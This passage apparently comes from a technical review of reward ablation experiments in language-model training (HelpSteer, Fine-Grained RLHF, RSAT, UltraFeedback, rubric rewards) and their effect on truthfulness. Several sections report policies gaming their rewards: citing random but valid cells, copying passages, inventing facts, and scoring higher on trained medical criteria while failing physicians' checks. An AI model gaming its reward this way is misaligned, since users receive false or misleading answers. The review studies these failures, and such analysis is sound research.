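| All four Open Assistant labels | 7.36 | 0.5557 | 3.244 | 8.483 | 1,022 |
| All nine | 6.29 | 0.4930 | 8.199 | 7.852 | 604 |

Perplexity is the measure of coherence, and lower is better.

When Wang and colleagues removed helpfulness, TruthfulQA scores rose. They conclude that optimising for helpfulness alone, as most RLHF does, may make a model less correct than it could be. Removing correctness lowered MT-Bench scores more than any other removal, so they also conclude that a model not explicitly trained to be truthful may become much less helpful. The model trained without correctness wrote at a higher grade level, and they warn that models could learn to produce sophisticated text with little basis in fact.

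### Problems with this reading

Removing any one of four attributes lowered the TruthfulQA score. Removing correctness lowered it least, by 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 for coherence, 2.4 for complexity and 4.0 for verbosity. If these drops reflected how much each label matters for truthfulness, the verbosity label would be nearly three times as important as the correctness label, and it is hard to see why.

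The rise in TruthfulQA score when helpfulness is removed is also only 1.4 points, a difference that is barely detectable with 817 questions even under favourable assumptions. Wang and colleagues evaluated each model once, saying that automatic evaluation hardly varies between runs, and they report no repeated training. The table gives some idea of how much the scores might vary between training runs. Removing verbosity alone led to a TruthfulQA score 1.8 points lower than removing all five HelpSteer labels. Unless the labels interact in an unusual way, differences of one or two points between these runs mean little.

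The MT-Bench results have a similar problem. The five models with one label missing scored between 6.92 and 7.17, closer to one another than to the full model at 7.54. Every comparison uses the same full model, so if its score was 0.3 too high because of luck or more careful tuning, all five removals look 0.3 more harmful than they are. Removing correctness lowered the score by 0.62, which is large enough that the effect may be real. But that is only 0.15 more than the drop from removing verbosity, which is too little to rank the two.

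Wang and colleagues also still prompted the model for helpful answers in the run without helpfulness. They kept the Open Assistant quality label in the prompt, set to 4, and they describe quality as the closest equivalent of helpfulness in that dataset. This run therefore provides little evidence about a model that nobody optimises for helpfulness.

A direct test of whether optimising for helpfulness alone makes a model less correct would keep only the helpfulness label. The closest run in the table used only the Open Assistant labels, which include quality but not factual accuracy. It scored 0.5393 on TruthfulQA, 4.6 points more than the model without any labels and 2.2 points less than the full model. If these differences are real, asking for quality made the model more truthful, and adding the HelpSteer labels made it somewhat more so. This fits a weak version of the first conclusion,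 that optimising for helpfulness alone is not the best way to get correct answers, but it doesn't suggest that helpfulness and correctness conflict.

The first row and the last three form a small factorial design. The HelpSteer labels raised TruthfulQA by 6.3 points on their own, but by only 2.2 when added to the Open Assistant labels. The Open Assistant labels raised it by 4.6 points on their own and by 0.6 when added to the HelpSteer labels. On MT-Bench, the HelpSteer labels added 1.07 points on their own and 0.64 when added to the Open Assistant labels. The two groups of labels therefore partly duplicate each other. The most reliable effects in the table are those of the full set of nine labels, which raised TruthfulQA by 6.8 points and MT-Bench by 1.25.

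### Which HelpSteer removals affected their own measure

Wang and colleagues also say that removing an attribute lowered the score meant to measure it. This is true of all five attributes, but the effect was specific only for complexity and verbosity. Removing complexity lowered the grade level more than any other single removal did, and removing verbosity shortened the answers most. Removing helpfulness lowered MT-Bench less than any other removal did. Removing coherence raised perplexity by 0.10, less than removing helpfulness, correctness or verbosity did.

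The label correlations probably explain this. When a label is missing, the model falls back on answers that typically go with the remaining labels. In the HelpSteer data, a linear prediction from a helpfulness score of 4 gives these expected scores for the other attributes:

| Attribute | Requested with the label | Expected from helpfulness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4 | 3.9 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.9 |
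| Verbosity | 4 | 1.8 |
| Complexity | 4 | 1.7 |

Removing the correctness label thus hardly changes the request for correct answers, while removing the verbosity label greatly changes the request for long ones. The calculation is rough because it ignores the other labels, and the Open Assistant answers may have different correlations. But it implies that SteerLM with these labels could not have shown much about correctness, even with many repeated runs.

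TruthfulQA was also a poor measure of the correctness attribute. Many HelpSteer prompts are requests to summarize, rewrite or extract information from a supplied text, and a model could improve at these tasks without avoiding any more of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A 13-billion-parameter model predicted the correctness labels for the Open Assistant answers, and it is very unlikely to have contained more factual knowledge than the 70-billion-parameter model trained on those labels.

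### Fine-Grained RLHF

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, removed attributes from a reward in PPO. Their policy was T5-large, a small model by current standards, which had to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. It first learned from 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then marked the errors in its answers to other questions, and the researchers trained three reward models on these marks:

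- *Relevance* gives +1 for each sub-sentence that is free of irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text, and −1 for each other one. Commas and semicolons separate sub-sentences.
- *Factuality* gives +1 for each sentence without errors or claims that the passages do not support, and −1 for each other sentence.
- *Completeness* gives one score to the whole answer, which is lower if important information is missing.

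Wu and colleagues gave relevance a weight of 0.3, factuality 0.5 and completeness 0.3, then set each weight to zero in turn. The scores below are for the 500 development questions, averaged over three training runs. ROUGE measures the overlap in wording with a human-written answer.

| Reward | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 97 |
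| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

The relevance and factuality columns show the shares of sub-sentences and sentences, respectively, in which the reward model finds no error. Removing the factuality reward cut the share of correct sentences from 82.5% to 64.0%. Training on relevance and completeness alone thus made the answers less factual than those of the supervised model, which scored 73.5% without reinforcement learning. By the covariance rule, factuality must have covaried negatively with the rest of the reward over much of the training.

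The reward formula may explain this result. A true but off-topic sentence with two sub-sentences gets 0.5 for factuality and loses 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for relevance, so adding it lowers the total reward by 0.1, before any effect on completeness. Without the factuality reward, adding it lowers the total by 0.6, while an on-topic sentence with two sub-sentences raises the total by 0.6 whether it is true or false. The policy then gets the most reward by answering the question directly and leaving out supporting text from the passages. Wu and colleagues observed this behavior, along with many invented facts.

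One of their example questions is how much it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. According to the passages, the whole disaster cost about $2 billion, including compensation, towing and scrapping. The policy trained on all three rewards gives some background on the accident and then correctly gives this figure as the cost of the whole disaster. The policy trained without the factuality reward gives $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship, which answers the question more directly but is false.

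Removing the relevance reward instead made answers 76% longer. The same off-topic sentence now earned 0.5 instead of losing 0.1, so the policy copied long stretches of the passages, sometimes twice. Completeness rose to 0.742, and factuality fell only to 0.771. But each answer contained an estimated 2.3 times as many wrong sentences as with all three rewards. This estimate multiplies the average length by the share of wrong sentences and assumes that sentences are about equally long. Without the factuality reward, the estimate is about 1.6 times as many, although the answers are shorter.

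Removing the completeness reward did the least damage. The completeness score fell to 0.123, still above the supervised model's 0.065. Removing the factuality reward instead lowered the completeness score much further, to −0.177. Both rewards encourage copying from the passages, so the factuality reward partly substitutes for the completeness reward.

The training curves also show this competition. Relevance rose quickly over the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then rose. Factuality rose throughout. Wu and colleagues compare relevance to precision and completeness to recall. Including more of the passages makes an answer more complete but also adds irrelevant material.

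### How reliable these scores are

This experiment used the same reward models for training and evaluation, so the 82.5% for factuality may be too high, and the drop to 64.0% may overstate the effect of removing the factuality reward. The comparison between the supervised model and the policy without that reward does not have this problem, because neither was trained on the factuality reward.

However, the factuality model classified only 77.8% of sentences correctly, and its mistakes were often on sentences that rephrase the passages instead of copying them. The policy without the factuality reward probably wrote more such sentences. The figure for the policy without the relevance reward is even less certain, because its answers consist largely of irrelevant text. Annotators did not check such text for factual errors, and the factuality model did not train on sentences whose only marked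 error was irrelevance. Wu and colleagues used human evaluation for their main comparison, but for the ablation they report only automatic scores and their own impressions of the outputs.

Most of this effect would not have shown up in ROUGE scores. ROUGE fell by 1.1 points without the factuality reward, to about the level of the supervised model. A general measure of answer quality may barely change when an answer's main claim becomes false, because most of the words stay the same.

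### Changing a weight instead of removing it

Wu and colleagues also varied the weight on relevance while keeping the other two weights fixed. These results are for the 948 test questions, on which the supervised model scored 0.513 for relevance, 0.749 for factuality and −0.053 for completeness:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
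| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 110 |

Small changes in the relevance weight moved the factuality score by ten points, although the factuality weight stayed at 0.5. At a relevance weight of 0.4, nearly all of the gain in factuality over the supervised model disappeared. Adding the true but off-topic sentence from above lowers the reward by 0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4 and by 0.1 at 0.3, but raises it by 0.1 at 0.2. Wu and colleagues read 30 sets of answers and found that 24 fitted the pattern in the table, with short answers more relevant but less factual and complete.

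They conclude that a higher weight on relevance leads to more factual errors, which is true of the share of wrong sentences but probably not of their number. Answers at a weight of 0.4 are a quarter shorter than answers at 0.3, so by the same rough calculation as before, they contain about as many wrong sentences. The shorter answers mostly leave out correct background. More than 80% of the factual errors that annotators marked were in sentences that directly answer the question, so a policy that writes only such sentences has lower factual precision even if it makes no more false claims. At a weight of 0.2, both the share and the number of wrong sentences were lower.

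Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.2 raised factuality, but removing relevance altogether lowered it (from 0.825 to 0.771 on the development questions). If the second result is not just an artefact of the factuality model, a small reduction in the weight and complete removal have opposite effects. In that case, a leave-one-out ablation would mislead a developer deciding whether to reduce a weight slightly.

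### RSAT

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, studied a more specific kind of truthfulness, namely whether the evidence that a model cites supports what it says. Their models answer questions about tables. Each step of the reasoning has to cite the table cells it relies on, so that a user can check it. The models first learned the format from 1,000 examples by Claude Opus 4.5 and then trained with GRPO on 500 questions, with eight answers per question. The reward was

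answer F1 + 0.3 × citation validity + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × parsimony

with a penalty of 1 for output in the wrong format. Answer F1 measures the overlap in words with the reference answer. A citation is valid if the cell exists. For faithfulness, a separate model that judges whether one text follows from another estimates the probability that the cited cells support the step. Parsimony is highest for steps that cite at most three cells and reaches zero at eight.

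The ablation covered the largest model from each of two families, which the researchers tested on 500 questions:

| Reward | Qwen 7B: F1 | Faithfulness | Parsimony | Llama 8B: F1 | Faithfulness | Parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 0.576 | 0.234 | 0.888 | 0.555 | 0.288 | 0.830 |
| All terms | 0.619 | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.647 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Without faithfulness | 0.635 | 0.117 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.031 | 0.996 |
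| Without parsimony | 0.612 | 0.952 | 0.604 | 0.626 | 0.899 | 0.575 |
| Without citation validity | 0.605 | 0.934 | 0.993 | 0.617 | 0.938 | 1.000 |

Without the faithfulness reward, faithfulness fell from 0.977 to 0.117 on Qwen and from 0.972 to 0.031 on Llama, while the answers stayed about as accurate. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy describe these models' citations as essentially random. The cited cells exist and are few, as the remaining rewards require, but they do not support the reasoning. F1 rose slightly on Qwen, which the researchers interpret as a mild tension between answering well and justifying the answer, but it fell slightly on Llama, so the evidence for this tension is inconsistent.

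As in Fine-Grained RLHF, the same model supplied both the reward and the evaluation score. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this and offer two arguments that the gains in faithfulness are real. The first is that a policy that merely exploited the scoring model would not depend so heavily on the faithfulness reward. But a policy has no reason to exploit a score it isn't rewarded for, so the score would be expected to collapse without that reward whether the gains were real or not. The second argument is that F1 also improved over the supervised model, by 0.09 on average over six models. But in the ablation, Qwen and Llama improved just as much on F1 without the faithfulness reward, so the answer reward alone is enough to explain the gain.

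One reason for doubt is that answers became much shorter during training, and some models ended up with a single reasoning step. A short step that only restates a cell's content is easy to support. The researchers call for a human evaluation to settle this. Without the faithfulness reward, both models fell below their supervised starting points, which is more convincing, for the same reason as before. The supervised models tended to cite many cells, sometimes whole rows, which probably included some of the right ones by chance. The parsimony reward then pushed the policy to cite fewer cells, and nothing in the remaining reward made it keep the right ones.

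Removing the parsimony reward also made parsimony fall below its starting point. The models then cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two, presumably because citing more cells makes it more likely that some of them support the step. Removing the reward for valid citations had little effect because the supervised models already cited cells that exist almost every time.

### When a removal affects its own measure

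Removing an attribute affected the measure of that attribute to very different degrees in the three experiments. In the HelpSteer rows, the baseline is the model trained on the same answers without labels.

| Experiment | Removed attribute | Measure | Starting point | All attributes | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | TruthfulQA MC2 | 0.493 | 0.561 | 0.547 |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | MT-Bench | 6.29 | 7.54 | 7.17 |
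| Fine-Grained RLHF | Completeness | Its reward model | 0.065 | 0.266 | 0.123 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | Factuality | Its reward model | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.640 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | Relevance | Its reward model | 0.514 | 0.516 | 0.249 |
| RSAT, Qwen 7B | Faithfulness | Its scoring model | 0.234 | 0.977 | 0.117 |
| RSAT, Qwen 7B | Parsimony | Cells cited per step | 0.888 | 0.992 | 0.604 |

The effect of removing an attribute seems to depend mainly on what the remaining attributes reward. Helpful answers in HelpSteer are nearly always correct, so the helpfulness label stood in for the correctness label, and removing the correctness label reduced the gain over the starting point by only a fifth. In Fine-Grained RLHF, factuality partly substituted for completeness. When the remaining rewards worked against the removed attribute, its score fell below the starting point, as happened with factuality,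 relevance, faithfulness and parsimony.

The training method probably matters as well. SteerLM imitates the same human-written answers whichever labels are present. A policy in PPO or GRPO trains on its own answers and can drift towards whatever the remaining terms reward, such as copied passages or random citations. None of these studies tried both methods on the same attributes, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from the effect of the attributes.

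The studies also differ in how closely the measure matches the reward, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues used independent benchmarks, on which any effect will be smaller than on the score that the policy was optimising. If Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy had reported only answer F1, they would have found no effect from the faithfulness reward. Removing an attribute can leave a general benchmark score unchanged and still make a large difference to the quality that the attribute was meant to protect.

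### Later removal experiments

Several later studies removed rewards from reinforcement learning, mostly for tasks other than answering questions truthfully. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) is the closest to the subject. It trains a model to stop naming certain things in images and to describe them more generally instead. The training used three rewards, and removing each one caused a different failure. Without the penalty for naming a forbidden concept, the forgetting score on one dataset fell from 99.25 to 78.75. Without the reward for a sensible general description, the model tended to replace the forbidden word with something unrelated, which made false descriptions much more common. Without the reward for retained knowledge, the model got worse at recognising everything else. The three aims overlap little, which may be why every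 removal had a visible effect.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) used five rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model to call software tools, then retrained it with each reward removed in turn. Removing the reward for well-chosen arguments lowered the average score on one tool-use benchmark by 4.2 points but raised the score on another, apparently because the model called tools more aggressively when poor arguments did not reduce its reward. On the second benchmark alone, this reward would have looked harmful. The largest loss on that benchmark, 6.6 points, came from changing the form of a reward by replacing a task-dependent efficiency target with a fixed one.

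*What Broke & Why* (2026) removed all auxiliary rewards and trained a policy on answer F1 alone. The policy collapsed into calling its tools repeatedly, and the researchers stopped the run after about 600 steps. When they kept the auxiliary rewards but no longer made them conditional on a correct answer, the policy did not collapse but performed worse. The experiments that remove one auxiliary reward at a time are not all finished, so it is unclear which of these rewards prevented the collapse.

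Two studies of question answering are more relevant but add little evidence on removing a single attribute. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, adapted the method of Wu and colleagues to answers with citations, with separate rewards for correct content, supported sentences and useful citations. Their ablation optimised one objective at a time without reinforcement learning. They sampled several continuations for each sentence, kept those with the highest reward and fine-tuned on the results. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's in 54.4% of cases when the reward included relevance and in 43.5% when it covered factual precision alone.

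Training time is one reason such experiments tend to be small. *ReFIne* uses a four-part reward, but Sun and colleagues tested removing the rewards for section references and calibrated confidence only on their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, because a single GRPO run took about two days. At that rate, the 21 runs of a credible five-attribute study would take about six weeks on the same hardware, and longer for a model the size of Wang and colleagues'.

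## Same-data comparisons of one overall score with several, and of PPO with DPO

A developer who keeps every attribute can score each one separately or ask for one overall judgement. Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods on the same data, as part of a study of 14 preference datasets. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained on example answers but not on preferences. They trained it with DPO on each dataset and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. Their truthfulness score is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which two trained classifiers judge the model's written answer to be both true and informative, so a refusal should earn nothing. Their instruction-following score averages IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval.

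### Two labels for the same answers

Ivison and colleagues used 60,908 examples from UltraFeedback and chose the preferred answers either by GPT-4's overall score or by the average of its four aspect scores:

| Label | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
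| Overall score | 55.6 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Averaged aspects | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Averaging the aspect scores raised truthfulness and instruction following by 1.7 points each compared with using one overall score. On TruthfulQA, that is about 14 of 817 questions. If the two models' answers are scored differently on 15% of questions, the difference is 1.2 standard errors. Each model also comes from a single training run. Training on either label raised truthfulness by at least 11 points, so most of the gain did not depend on which label the researchers used.

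Cui and colleagues found a similar small advantage in reward models. The model trained on averaged aspect scores had a mean accuracy of 71.0% on four sets of human preferences, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on overall scores. About three quarters of this gap came from WebGPT, where the accuracies were 65.2% and 62.0%. The comparison probably understates the effect of the labels, because both models also learned from other datasets whose labels were the same for both.

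Both studies use the same labels, though, so neither can separate the effect of scoring several aspects from the effect of showing GPT-4 four answers at once. A clean test would also show GPT-4 four answers at once when it gives overall scores.

Averaging also does not guarantee that the more truthful answer gets the higher overall score. Suppose answer A scores 5 for instruction-following, 3 for truthfulness, 5 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, and answer B scores 4, 5, 4 and 4. A has the higher average, 4.5 to 4.25, although it scores two points lower for truthfulness.

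### Comparisons between datasets

Ivison and colleagues also conclude that datasets with separate attribute scores tend to do better than datasets with overall judgements, even much larger ones. For HelpSteer, they averaged every attribute except verbosity to choose the preferred answer. They trained on some of the larger datasets twice, once on a large set and once on 60,908 examples:

| Dataset | Source of the preference | Examples | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average |
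|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | People, averaged attributes | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People, overall | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HH-RLHF | People, overall | 60,908 | 60.0 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 60,908 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| Nectar | A model's ranking | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
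| Nectar | A model's ranking | 60,908 | 68.1 | 48.4 | 58.4 |

On average, HelpSteer matches the full HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the examples, but it is 5.3 points behind on truthfulness. It matches the smaller HH-RLHF set on truthfulness with less than a sixth of the examples. The separate scores may explain little of this apparent efficiency gain, because the two datasets also have different prompts, answers and annotators.

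Nectar is a problem for the general claim because it has no attribute scores, yet at equal size its truthfulness score (68.1) falls between those of the two versions of UltraFeedback. A language model supplied the preferences in both datasets. The number of examples also matters. Larger sets mean more training steps, which may have moved the policy further from its starting point.

Another part of the study compared answers from strong, middling and weak models within UltraFeedback, with 10,000 prompts each. The resulting policies scored 58.9, 60.6 and 60.5 on truthfulness, so the quality of the answers mattered little. Ivison and colleagues take this as a sign that separate attribute scores matter more than answer quality, but the experiment can't show that, because all three sets used the averaged aspect scores.

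Factuality, measured as accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU, stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 for all the datasets. The gains in truthfulness therefore probably reflect a change in how the model answers misleading questions, with little or no new knowledge. The two scores can differ widely, as they did for Llama 2 Chat 13B, which scored 88.0 on truthfulness and only 53.2 on MMLU.

### TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback

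Cui and colleagues included all of TruthfulQA's questions among UltraFeedback's prompts, so a policy trained on the full dataset is trained on the test questions. They chose these questions partly because TruthfulQA's reference answers make it easier for GPT-4 to judge whether an answer's expressed uncertainty is justified. Some of the labels may therefore reflect the benchmark's answers.

Ivison and colleagues trained a model on the TruthfulQA prompts alone and got a truthfulness score of 55.7, slightly below the 56.6 before training. This is only a partial answer, because 811 examples allow few training steps and the same questions might have more effect when mixed with 60,000 others.

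Their main comparison used a cleaned release of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, so direct contamination is unlikely to explain the scores of 67.6 and 69.3. The separate test evidently went back to the uncleaned version, because its prompt sets add up to 63,966, one fewer than the original dataset's 63,967. Contamination could still affect the TruthfulQA scores of studies that train on the original release.

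### The effect of which answers are compared

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) kept the scoring rule fixed and varied which answers were paired. Thirty language models answered each UltraFeedback prompt, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects as in UltraFeedback. The answer with the higher average in each pair was treated as the preferred one. The researchers adopted this rule partly because of the results of Ivison and colleagues and did not test it against an overall score. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show how the choice of aspects affects the result, but it does show that the choice of pairs can change it.

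They trained Tülu 3 8B with DPO on a version of UltraFeedback without the test questions. The table gives the change from the untrained model's scores of 0.468 on TruthfulQA and 0.083 on AlpacaEval 2:

| How the pair was chosen | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | +0.055 | +0.030 |
| Two answers at random | +0.056 | +0.077 |
| Best and worst of the thirty | +0.150 | +0.289 |
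| MaxMinLCB, which tends to pair two strong answers | +0.006 | +0.027 |
| Qwen 3 32B always preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B | +0.130 | +0.316 |

With the same prompts, the choice of pairs changed TruthfulQA scores by up to 14 points, about eight times the difference between UltraFeedback's two labels in the earlier study. Differences between training runs cannot explain this. The standard deviation on TruthfulQA was 0.001 over five seeds on fixed data, and at most 0.010 when the researchers also repeated the selection of pairs.

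The last row is the most surprising because its pairs need no scores. The larger model's answer always counts as better, yet the policy became much more truthful by this measure than with GPT-4's scores on the original pairs. Melikidze and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that a large gap in quality between the two answers gives a clearer signal. If so, how the score is composed should matter less for such pairs, since an answer that is better on every attribute wins under any positive weights. The choice between overall and averaged scores would matter mainly when two answers are close in quality, or when each is better on a different attribute.

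One side result does favour the aspect scores. The researchers also tried labels from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that gives each answer a single score and that outperformed their judge on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. In early experiments, policies trained on its labels did significantly worse than those trained on the judge's labels. But the two sources of labels differ in much more than the number of scores.

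### PPO and DPO on the same preferences

Even with the labels fixed, the training algorithm can change the direction of the effect on truthfulness. For five datasets, Ivison and colleagues trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model fitted to the same examples:

| Dataset | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO | Difference | Instruction following, DPO | Instruction following, PPO |
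|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.2 | 54.2 | −2.0 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 58.5 | 55.8 | −2.7 | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 60.0 | 58.0 | −2.0 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Nectar | 68.1 | 60.1 | −8.0 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged aspects | 69.3 | 71.5 | +2.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

Across five datasets, PPO was on average 2.5 points less truthful than DPO. Much of this difference comes from Nectar, and without that dataset the average is 1.1 points. The 2.5-point average is also only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so five datasets are too few for a firm conclusion. On UltraFeedback, PPO was more truthful than DPO.

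On Nectar, PPO scored eight points lower than DPO on truthfulness but slightly higher on average across the benchmarks (58.7 against 58.4). A developer who compared only the averages would have chosen PPO and missed the loss of truthfulness.

PPO's result on UltraFeedback also depended on the reward model and the prompts. With Llama 3 8B as the base, PPO scored lower than DPO on truthfulness when its reward model had 8 billion parameters (69.6 against 71.4) and higher when it had 70 billion (72.8). When the researchers kept the larger reward model and replaced some of the training prompts with mathematics and coding prompts, truthfulness fell to 62.4. Reasoning fell by 20 points in the same run, which suggests a general failure of training. On Llama 2, the same change of prompts lowered truthfulness by only 1.3 points.

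A plausible explanation is that PPO, unlike DPO, lets the policy find new answers that the reward model overrates. PPO would then gain more from a reward model that detects falsehoods and lose more with one that does not. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. The two algorithms also had different settings: DPO used a β of 0.01 and three passes over the data, while PPO used a β of 0.05 (0.0325 with the large reward model) and one pass.

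### The drop in truthfulness with HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues saw a larger contrast when they trained Llama 3 70B with HelpSteer2. The supervised model in the first row had learned from Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations, and was the starting point for DPO and PPO:

| Training | Scores used | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA MC2 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | None | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.87 |
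| DPO | Annotators' helpfulness scores | 8.04 | 0.6321 | 30.70 |
| A further round of DPO | Weighted sum from the reward model | 8.09 | 0.6328 | 29.17 |
| PPO | Weighted sum from the reward model | 8.13 | 0.5629 | 33.17 |
| SteerLM | All five attributes, as labels | 8.17 | 0.5919 | 31.10 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second iteration | All five attributes, as labels | 8.28 | 0.5913 | 29.93 |

DPO, which rewarded only helpfulness, raised the TruthfulQA score by 3.0 points, while PPO, which also rewarded correctness, lowered it by 4.0. The choice of reward seems at first to explain the difference.

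The composition is an unlikely cause. Helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated in HelpSteer2 that the two rules should usually prefer the same answer. Wang and colleagues use this correlation to explain the gain with DPO, since choosing the more helpful answer mostly means choosing the more correct one. The further round of DPO also used the same weighted sum and reward model as PPO, without any loss on TruthfulQA. That round changed the score by less than 0.1 points, so it was a weak test, but we see no sign in it that the weighted sum itself does harm.

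Wang and colleagues suspect that the HelpSteer2 prompts are responsible. Few of them are multiple-choice questions, so PPO may have let the policy drift and get worse at answering such questions. There are three reasons to doubt this explanation. First, the first round of DPO also used HelpSteer2 prompts, and its score rose. Second, MC2, at least in its original form, does not show the model a list of options. Third, Ivison and colleagues found lower truthfulness with PPO on four of five datasets when the models wrote their own answers.

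General drift from the starting model is still a reasonable guess. PPO had a very low KL penalty, and the researchers used MT-Bench in selecting checkpoints, so a checkpoint that had lost truthfulness could still be selected. It is hard to say more without repeated runs or a measure of how far the policies moved from the starting model.

The differences in helpfulness are small by comparison. PPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 1.4, and all the MT-Bench scores in the table are within 0.32 of each other. PPO's lower TruthfulQA score therefore came with little gain in helpfulness.

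The SteerLM rows also compare training with and without attribute labels on the same data. On Daring Anteater, requesting the highest correctness left the TruthfulQA score 1.1 points lower than supervised training without labels. On the Open Assistant conversations, labels from the same reward model raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.5137 to 0.5713 and the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44. The labels help the model tell good answers from bad ones, which matters more for Open Assistant, where quality varies widely, than for Daring Anteater, where most answers are already good.

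### Criteria written for each prompt

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly replaced fixed attributes with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one prompt. A judge model checks an answer against the list, and the result becomes the reward. Researchers can therefore compare two ways of combining the same criteria. The judge can give a separate verdict on each criterion, with the verdicts combined in a weighted sum, or it can read the whole list and give one overall judgement.

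Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, made this comparison in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, guided by a reference answer, and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. For the weighted sum, GPT-4o mini checked each criterion separately, and the reward was

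(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four categories. For the single judgement, GPT-4o mini read all the criteria and rated the answer from 1 to 10.

The single judgement gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune. They also tried a fixed list of generic criteria with equal weights, such as conciseness and correct information, which is the version closest to HelpSteer's fixed attributes. It did worse than criteria written for the prompt. They think it missed each prompt's specific requirements.

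A further experiment varied only what the judge knew while it gave a single rating. The test was 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that uses criteria by physicians:

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
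| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

The reward was a single number in every row, but the score rose by 8 to 12 points when the judge had criteria or a reference answer. An overall score can therefore work well if the judge has specific things to check. The small advantage of UltraFeedback's aspect scores might likewise come from the detailed guidelines GPT-4 followed for each aspect, rather than from the use of four numbers. However, GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the gains may reflect what that model tends to score highly. In addition, HealthBench measures the general quality of medical answers, and truthfulness is only part of that.

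### How a weighted sum lets criteria compensate

Under Gunjal and colleagues' weights, an answer that misses an essential criterion loses 1.0 but can regain it by meeting one important and one optional criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what happens when a policy exploits this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with a weighted sum and evaluated it with a different judge model. The policy's score on the detailed HealthBench criteria, the kind it had trained on, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which assess whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

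The trained policy wrote answers four times as long. It answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. But length was not the main cause, because shortening the answers by 42% did not change the score. A stronger KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

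Changing how the criteria were combined did help. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the policy recovered a third of the loss. When they instead used one judgement of the whole list, it recovered nearly 40%.

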